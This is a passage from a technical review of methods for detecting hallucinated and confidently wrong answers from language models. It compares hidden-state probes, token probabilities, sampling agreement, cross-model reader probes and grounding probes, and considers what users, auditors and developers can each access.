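Cheang and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information about a subject, not whether the answer is true. In correct recall, attention heads copy stored information from a person's name to the position where the model predicts the answer. If a misleading association is copied the same way, the hidden states should look much like those that produce a correct answer.

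Researchers gave the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 short prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. If the distribution changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it depended on stored information about that person. They classed the rest as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

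In the upper layers, hidden states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. The table shows how well different detectors separated each type of error from correct answers, measured by AUC.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
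| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The best probe is much weaker on associated errors, but it still beats token probability by 0.17 to 0.20. It beats agreement among samples, which requires no access to hidden states, by only 0.07 for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral.

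For Llama, the probe detected unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.93, but the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page detected them with an AUC of 0.87. The probe's high score may therefore mostly reflect how obscure the person is.

A different probe might detect associated errors better. The one in the table uses only the last layer, and it seems to use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. Cheang and colleagues' definition of associated errors may also have made them harder to detect. Blocking attention to the name probably changes a narrow distribution more than a broad one, so their rule may have selected confident errors whatever their cause. That would explain why token probability was no better than chance.

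Associated errors are more common for well-known people. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated. Among the least popular, the figures were 1% and 94%. A test set of mostly obscure people will therefore contain few of the errors that are hardest for probes to detect.

### Why the overall AUC hides confident errors

The overall AUC is an average over all the errors in the test. If a share q of them are confident, then

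AUC = q × AUC(confident) + (1 − q) × AUC(other)

where each term on the right compares one group of errors with all the correct answers. Suppose 20% of errors are confident. A detector that scores 0.95 on the other errors and 0.45 on the confident ones has an overall AUC of 0.85. So does a detector that scores 0.90 and 0.65. Their headline results are identical, but on confident errors the first is worse than guessing.

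In the Llama data from Cheang and colleagues, 16% of errors are associated. A detector with an AUC of 0.69 on these errors and 0.93 on the rest would score about 0.89 overall, and that figure alone would not show how much worse it does on associated errors.

A better test would sort answers into bands of nearly equal token confidence and compute the AUC within each band:

AUC(band) = the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct answer from the same band

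If the band is narrow enough, a score that depends only on token confidence will have an AUC of 0.5, so anything above that must come from other information. In the earlier invented example, probe A, which copied entropy, had an overall AUC of 0.80, and probe B, which fired only on low-entropy entities, had an overall AUC of 0.58. Within the low-entropy band, probe A scores 0.5 and probe B scores 0.94.

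The conditional gain would also have favoured probe B, but it is one average over the whole test set. The AUC within bands shows where the gain comes from.

A proper band test compares correct and wrong answers from the same confidence band. Tan et al. and Cheang et al. came close to this test, but they compared confident errors with correct answers of every confidence level.

Wrong labels are a particular problem among the most confident answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 very confident answers, of which 950 are correct. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones, it adds 19 false errors to the 50 real ones, so more than a quarter of the 69 apparent errors are correct answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues discarded between 10% and 45% of their apparent errors because the grading might have been wrong, for example where the model had used a synonym.

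### A test within one confidence band

Li and colleagues planned an analysis by confidence level for their cybersecurity tasks but did not obtain valid estimates. Wang (2026) obtained them in *Confidently Wrong* for questions about company filings, but measured confidence by agreement among samples instead of token probability. Three models read an excerpt and a table, reasoned step by step and gave a numerical answer. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

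Wang's linear probe used the hidden state averaged over the whole generated answer, from a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. The main comparison was with an output classifier, trained on the same labels, that used P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities. The table gives AUCs on FinQA, with the output classifier before the slash and the probe after it.

| Model | All answers | All eight samples agree | Some samples disagree |
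|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 / 0.786 | 0.646 / 0.766 | 0.655 / 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 / 0.764 | 0.540 / 0.701 | 0.711 / 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.724 / 0.776 | 0.646 / 0.755 | 0.692 / 0.715 |

For Llama, the probe's lead in AUC is only 0.015 on all answers but 0.161 on the confident ones. A reader who saw only the overall AUC would conclude that the probe adds almost nothing. Differences in agreement cannot explain the lead on confident answers, because those answers all have the same agreement. Unequal training cannot explain it either, because both detectors learned from the same labels.

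But the lead may come from learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, rather than from detecting whether a given answer is right. A second probe, which read only the hidden state at the end of the question, scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the confident answers. This matched the full probe for Llama and was only 0.04 lower for the other two models. Most of the signal was therefore present before the model wrote anything. A classifier that reads the question might also be able to learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong.

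Wang did not test a text classifier, but two controls suggest that one could do fairly well. In a pilot on 800 questions, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625. On the full FinQA set, a probe on the models' embedding layer scored between 0.67 and 0.70. At that layer, the model has not yet combined information across tokens, so the average hidden state is little more than a weighted word count. Both results cover all answers, so it is unclear how much of this signal would remain in the confident band.

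The probe outperformed the trained output classifier most on answers of the right size but with the wrong sign, scoring between 0.74 and 0.81 against the classifier's 0.47 to 0.61. The gap was nearly as large where the model had found the right numbers but combined them wrongly (0.70 to 0.74 against 0.50 to 0.56). Fabricated names and dates are a different problem, because FinQA's filings contain the numbers the model needs, whereas a model writing a biography has to recall the facts itself.

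Reviewers could use the probe to help decide which answers to check. If they checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that looked most suspicious, they would catch 40% of the confident errors using the probe, 38% using the question-only probe, and 25% using the output classifier.

However, the probe did not transfer well between the two sets of financial questions, FinQA and TAT-QA. Training on one and testing on the other reduced its AUC by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left it below the output signals. Even when the probe was trained and tested on TAT-QA, its lead over the best single output signal was uncertain because the confident band contained only 44 to 74 errors per model.

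### Falsehoods the model has learned

Probes can detect some confident errors. In these experiments, the best probe for each model scored between 0.63 and 0.86, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for token probability where the studies report it. The scores are lowest for recall of simple facts about people, which is probably the task closest to fabricated entities. This fits Cheang and colleagues' argument that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, although they seem to contain a weaker signal about whether it is true.

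A probe on a model's hidden states can't be expected to detect a falsehood that the model has stored just like a fact. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured would not help, because the model has no competing right answer. A probe might still beat chance by learning from its labels that certain topics attract myths, but a text classifier could learn the same thing.

None of these studies tested detectors on learned falsehoods separately. *HACK* groups them with confident guesses and does not test detectors on that category. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used controlled experiments to study a related problem, errors caused by misleading correlations. Models often made these errors with high confidence, and both confidence scores and probes had trouble detecting them. The errors also persisted in larger models and after refusal training. To test learned falsehoods,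 researchers could train a model on a mix of invented facts and falsehoods, presented in the same style, and check whether a probe trained on other claims can distinguish the two.

A second model may help if it has not learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap suggests that most self-consistent errors are not widespread myths, since two models trained on much of the same web text would probably both have learned such myths.

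Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probe scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. The probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUC of 0.825. λ was chosen on validation data.

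| Second model | λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Even the models with 3 billion parameters detected Qwen2.5-7B's errors almost as well as Qwen2.5-7B itself did, so most of the signal does not depend on the internal state of the model that made the error. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states added only 0.005 when Llama-3.1-70B was the second model, and nothing when Qwen2.5-72B was, in which case the best weight for them was zero.

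The large models may simply answer more of the questions correctly. If so, it might be enough to ask the second model the same question and check whether its answer matches. Because the overlap is only 9.6%, this could catch most self-consistent errors without using hidden states, although it would also raise a false alarm whenever only the second model was wrong. Tan and colleagues do not include this comparison in their main results.

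## What the advantage means for access to model internals

In tests by Tan and colleagues, a larger model's hidden states detected Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors better than Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states did. If that holds more widely, a detector needs hidden states, but they need not come from the model that wrote the answer, so anyone with an open-weight model could check text from a closed one. But if the useful signal exists only inside the writing model, only developers and the people they give white-box access can use the best detectors.

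Published tests suggest that a second model can recover most of a probe's advantage when the two models are about equally strong. It is still unclear whether a second model can do this for a much stronger one.

### Probes that read other models' answers

The most direct test is a cross-model experiment by Obeso and colleagues. LoRA probes applied to other models' answers usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of their same-model results. The five open models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

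On LongFact, the LoRA probes on the two Llama models led the better token score by 0.13 and 0.19 when the models read their own answers. If having a different model read the answers lowered a probe's score by 0.02 to 0.04, the probe would keep between 70% and 90% of that lead and do about as well as a linear probe on the writing model's own hidden states. These estimates are rough because each probe in the cross-model test was trained on one model's answers, while the probes in the main results were trained on all five models' answers.

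An outside reader writes nothing, so it also doesn't matter if the LoRA adapters make its own answers worse.

Probes on larger models did better on every set of answers, which implies that the best detector for the 8B Llama model's answers was a probe on a bigger model. Larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of this. Every probe did better on answers from smaller models than on those from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models' answers include true facts that smaller models haven't learned, so probes on the smaller models can't recognise them as true.

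The training labels carried over too. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well after training on Llama-3.1-8B's annotated answers as on Mistral's own, with differences within 0.02. Reusing the annotated answers, which are public, avoids the step that takes the most work. Others have found the same kind of transfer on long answers. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, for example, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of smaller open models to check text from other models.

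### What the reader may already know

A probe on one model can detect fabrications in another model's text for reasons unrelated to the writing model's internal state. If Llama-3.3-70B has learned that a treaty dates from 1951, its hidden states may reflect the conflict when it processes text that gives the year as 1954. The cross-model result is therefore good evidence that fabrications can be detected without access to the writing model's internals, but poor evidence about what that model's hidden states contain.

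The five models probably encode many of the same facts, since their developers trained them on similar web text within about a year of each other. Claude also labelled all the answers, so a probe that learned which claims Claude tends to label as fabricated would apply the same pattern to every other model's text.

The prompts may also help the probe. LongFact++ has about 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, and the researchers removed only the test questions from the training data. A probe could have learned from the labels that a claim about a topic is false and then been tested on the same claim in an answer to a different question.

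When the writer is a much stronger model than the reader, the main danger is probably that the reader will flag true but obscure facts as fabricated. Suppose the writer produces 1,000 entities, of which 50 are fabricated and 950 are genuine. The reader flags 35 of the fabricated ones. It recognises 800 of the genuine ones and wrongly flags 5% of those, or 40. It doesn't recognise the other 150 and wrongly flags 40% of them, or 60. Only 35 of its 135 flags, or 26%, are correct. If it had recognised all 950 genuine entities and flagged 5% of them, 42% of its flags would have been correct.

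These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by asking the reader a question about each entity, sorting the entities by whether the reader answered correctly, and computing the false-positive rate in each group. The most useful test would pair a small open reader with a current frontier model. The largest gap in the cross-model test was between readers of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

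### What the writing model's own states still add

Access to a model's internals is valuable only if it improves on what an outsider can already do. That calls for another conditional gain, with the reader included in the baseline:

Δ = AUC(S + R + H) − AUC(S + R)

Obeso and colleagues compared probes on a reader model with probes on the model that wrote the text, but they did not combine the two, so their results don't show how much combining them would improve detection. A reader probe that scores 0.03 lower than the same-model probe might miss the same errors and a few more, or it might catch quite different ones.

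The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who combined a probe on the writing model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a probe on a second model that read the text. Adding the writing model's states helped almost nothing when the reader had 70 billion parameters or more, but it raised the AUC by 0.023 and 0.032 with the two 3-billion-parameter readers. The writing model's states therefore helped more when the reader was the weaker model, as it is when someone checks a frontier model with a small open one. This evidence covers only short answers and one kind of error, and the baseline did not include token probabilities or entropy.

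### Asking the model directly

A user with no second model could ask the first one to check its own work. Obeso and colleagues tested this by quoting a sentence back to the model in a follow-up question and asking whether the sentence contained a hallucination, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They chose sentences in which the annotated entities were either all supported or all fabricated, and used equal numbers of each kind.

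On trivia questions, the two Llama models detected their own errors with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89, but on long answers the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68. The 70B model did much better than the 8B model. The researchers tried many prompts and reported the best one. Asking about whole sentences worked better than asking about single entities.

A user who sees only the word "Yes" or "No" also can't adjust a threshold. The AUC of such a detector is simply an average:

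AUC = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

An AUC of 0.68 could therefore mean that the model catches half of the fabricated sentences and wrongly flags 14% of the supported ones.

Fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences helped only slightly, which is odd. The model's preference for "Yes" is the difference between two logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the normalised final hidden state h:

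z(Yes) − z(No) = (w(Yes) − w(No)) · h

A model fine-tuned with LoRA to answer "Yes" or "No" is much the same kind of detector as a LoRA probe. The main differences are that it reads the hidden state after the follow-up question, not at the entity, and that it learns from one label per sentence. With a better set-up it should perform closer to the probe, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning traces or different training data might have helped. Their test shows that asking a simple question works badly on long answers from these two models, but not how well a current frontier model would judge its own answers, particularly if it could reason first.

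### Answers checked against a supplied passage

Many commercial systems retrieve documents and ask a model to answer from them. The detector then has to decide whether the documents support the answer, not whether the answer is true. This is much easier for an outside reader, which can compare the answer with the documents without knowing the fact.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) tested reader models on this task with RAGTruth. The reader model processes the passage, the question and the finished response in one pass. The probe averages the hidden states over the response's tokens at a layer near the middle of the model, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a logistic regression. It learned from 15,090 human-annotated responses. It gives one score for the whole response, so it doesn't locate the unsupported words.

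The AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four readers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table breaks down the 14B reader's results by the model that wrote the response. The text classifier is LettuceDetect-large, a 396-million-parameter network trained on the same annotations to mark unsupported spans. The last column averages the classifier's score with the probe's.

| Writing model | Responses with unsupported content | Text classifier | Probe on the reader | Both |
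|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Average of the six | | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All responses together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

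The headline figure of 0.894 is inflated because it comes from testing all the responses together, where a detector can score higher by learning that Mistral's responses are usually worse than GPT-4's. When each model's responses are tested separately, the average is 0.857.

The text classifier doesn't need a large reader and scores within about 0.03 of the probe. Both detectors need only text from the writing model, and combining them gives the best result.

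The probe also works on text from models it has not seen in training. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it with one writing model left out at a time. In the strictest version, they also made sure no test passage appeared in the training data with another model's response. The AUC changed by −0.003 on average, and by −0.018 to 0.013 for individual models. They estimate that an unfamiliar writing model lowers the AUC by no more than about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023 and did the same kinds of task.

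The results for the two GPT models are lower than for the open models. This might mean that stronger writers are harder to check even when the reader has the passage, but the difference could easily be noise, because the test by Rathmayr and colleagues included only 42 unsupported responses from GPT-4. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found no such drop. They tested seven readers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth and got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Their two best readers both scored 0.849 on GPT-4's responses, their highest score for any writer.

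The results of Singh and colleagues may also be too high. They seem to have split RAGTruth's responses at random, and because RAGTruth pairs each passage with responses from all six models, the same passage could appear in both training and test data. Their detector also doesn't test hidden states alone, since it uses word overlap with the passage and the score of a separate fact-checking model, although attention patterns contributed most. On a different benchmark, all seven readers scored 5 to 8 points lower in balanced accuracy than MiniCheck, a small text-only fact-checker. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to passages much longer than those in the training data.

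Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each reader directly whether any part of the response lacked support. The AUC fell to between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same reader. They conclude that the hidden state contains information that the reader's verdict lacks. But the comparison has the familiar problem of unequal supervision, because the probe used 15,090 labels and the direct question used none. They also tried only one prompt, and the below-chance score of 0.418 suggests that it worked poorly for at least one reader.

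Rathmayr and colleagues did not run a probe on the writing model's own activations, so their results don't show how much those activations would add. They compare their results with published figures for methods that they describe as needing the writing model's activations. One of these methods, LUMINA, has an AUC of 0.857 on responses from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, compared with 0.818 for the probe on its own. OpenAI doesn't publish those models' activations, so LUMINA's figure presumably also comes from another model reading the text.

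These results apply less well to fabricated entities in long answers, because here the reader had a passage to check the text against. When a model writes a biography from memory, there is no such passage, and the reader has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Which providers return token probabilities

Token scores require the least computation of any alternative to a probe, but users can calculate them only if the provider returns token probabilities. As of late 2026, providers do not return these for several of the newest closed models.

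In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove the token-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and the guide implies that they still return token probabilities when reasoning is off. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model.

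Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a request can return the probability of each chosen token and of 1 to 20 top candidates. The description of these settings doesn't list the models that support them, and not all do. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quoted an error message rejecting such requests for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The developer J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

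Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. That document does not cover Claude's native interface.

| Provider | Alternatives per token | Returned | Not returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 in a user's request to GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off (implied) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
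| Google | 1 to 20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to a user | Gemini 3 models, according to a forum reply |
| Anthropic | None through the compatibility layer | None through the compatibility layer | All Claude models through the compatibility layer |

If a provider returns 20 alternatives, a user has enough for the trained entropy production rate detector, which uses 15. If it returns none, a user can still run the finished text through an open model and compute that model's token probabilities. These measure how unlikely the text is under the open model, and the entropy results on HalluEntity suggest this is probably a weaker signal.

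Sampling is still possible without token probabilities, but the interfaces make it less convenient. The compatibility layer for Claude returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. It also rejects temperatures below 1 on recent models. For long answers, semantic entropy needs an interface that can continue an answer from the middle.

### What more access would buy

A user of a closed model (the writer) can run an open model (the reader) over each answer. As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter reader adds about 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter writer. With the sizes reversed, the reader adds nearly nine times the writer's computation. Reading is faster than writing because the reader can process all the tokens at once. In tests by Rathmayr and colleagues on a data-centre GPU,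 one response took 60 milliseconds with the 3B reader and 198 with the 14B reader.

Semantic entropy takes far more computation. The method that Obeso and colleagues used samples ten continuations per entity, so an answer with 50 entities requires 500. To group the continuations by meaning, a judge also has to compare all 45 pairs in each set of ten, for a total of 2,250 comparisons. Even so, semantic entropy did much worse on long answers than their cross-model results suggest a reader model would.

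A user can ask a model with web search to check the few claims that matter most. The probes in this literature learned from labels that Claude produced this way, so search is more a standard for judging probes than an alternative to them. Search needs no access to the model that wrote the text, but it is too slow to run on every entity while a user waits.

An outside auditor usually has more time. To estimate how often a model fabricates citations, an auditor can collect a few thousand answers, check them with search and have people verify a sample. Hidden states add little to that. They matter more if the auditor wants to test a developer's probe, or to find out whether a model fabricates things that its own activations mark as unfamiliar. (Audits for deception or dangerous capabilities may need internals for other reasons, which these results don't address.)

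An auditor with access to activations may not need new labels. The cross-model training result suggests that the auditor could run the audited model over public annotated answers, record its hidden states and fit a linear probe to them. The developer could keep the model's weights private by accepting the probe's 4,097 parameters and returning one score per token. But it would have to limit the number of probes, because each unrounded score reveals one linear combination of the hidden state's values, and 4,096 independent probes would reveal all of them.

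Developers have access to every signal and have the lowest running costs. A linear probe can flag an entity as the model writes it, whereas a separate reader needs its own pass. About 2,000 annotated answers are enough to train a fairly good probe. Developers can also combine the probe with token scores and a separate reader. The conditional gains measured on short answers support adding the probe to token scores. But Obeso and colleagues judge their own probes not yet reliable enough for production use.

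The table covers fabricated entities in long answers written from memory, except where it mentions supplied documents.

| | User of a closed model | Outside auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signals available** | Text and repeated samples; up to 20 token probabilities per position from some models | The user's signals, plus any activations or weights that the developer shares | Text, samples, full token distributions, activations and weights |
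| **Extra computation** | One pass of an open model over each answer | Web searches for each entity in a sample of answers; one pass over annotated answers to train a probe | Almost none for a linear probe; one extra pass for a separate reader |
| **Labels** | Public annotated answers if they resemble the user's task, otherwise a few thousand new ones | Search-based labels with a human check; public labels may be enough for a probe | About 2,000 annotated answers for an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 |
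| **Best-supported detector** | LoRA probe on an open reader; with supplied documents, a grounding probe combined with a text classifier | Search-based checking to measure how often a model fabricates; a linear probe to test monitoring | Linear probe during writing, combined with token scores; a LoRA probe if its adapters leave the answers nearly unchanged |
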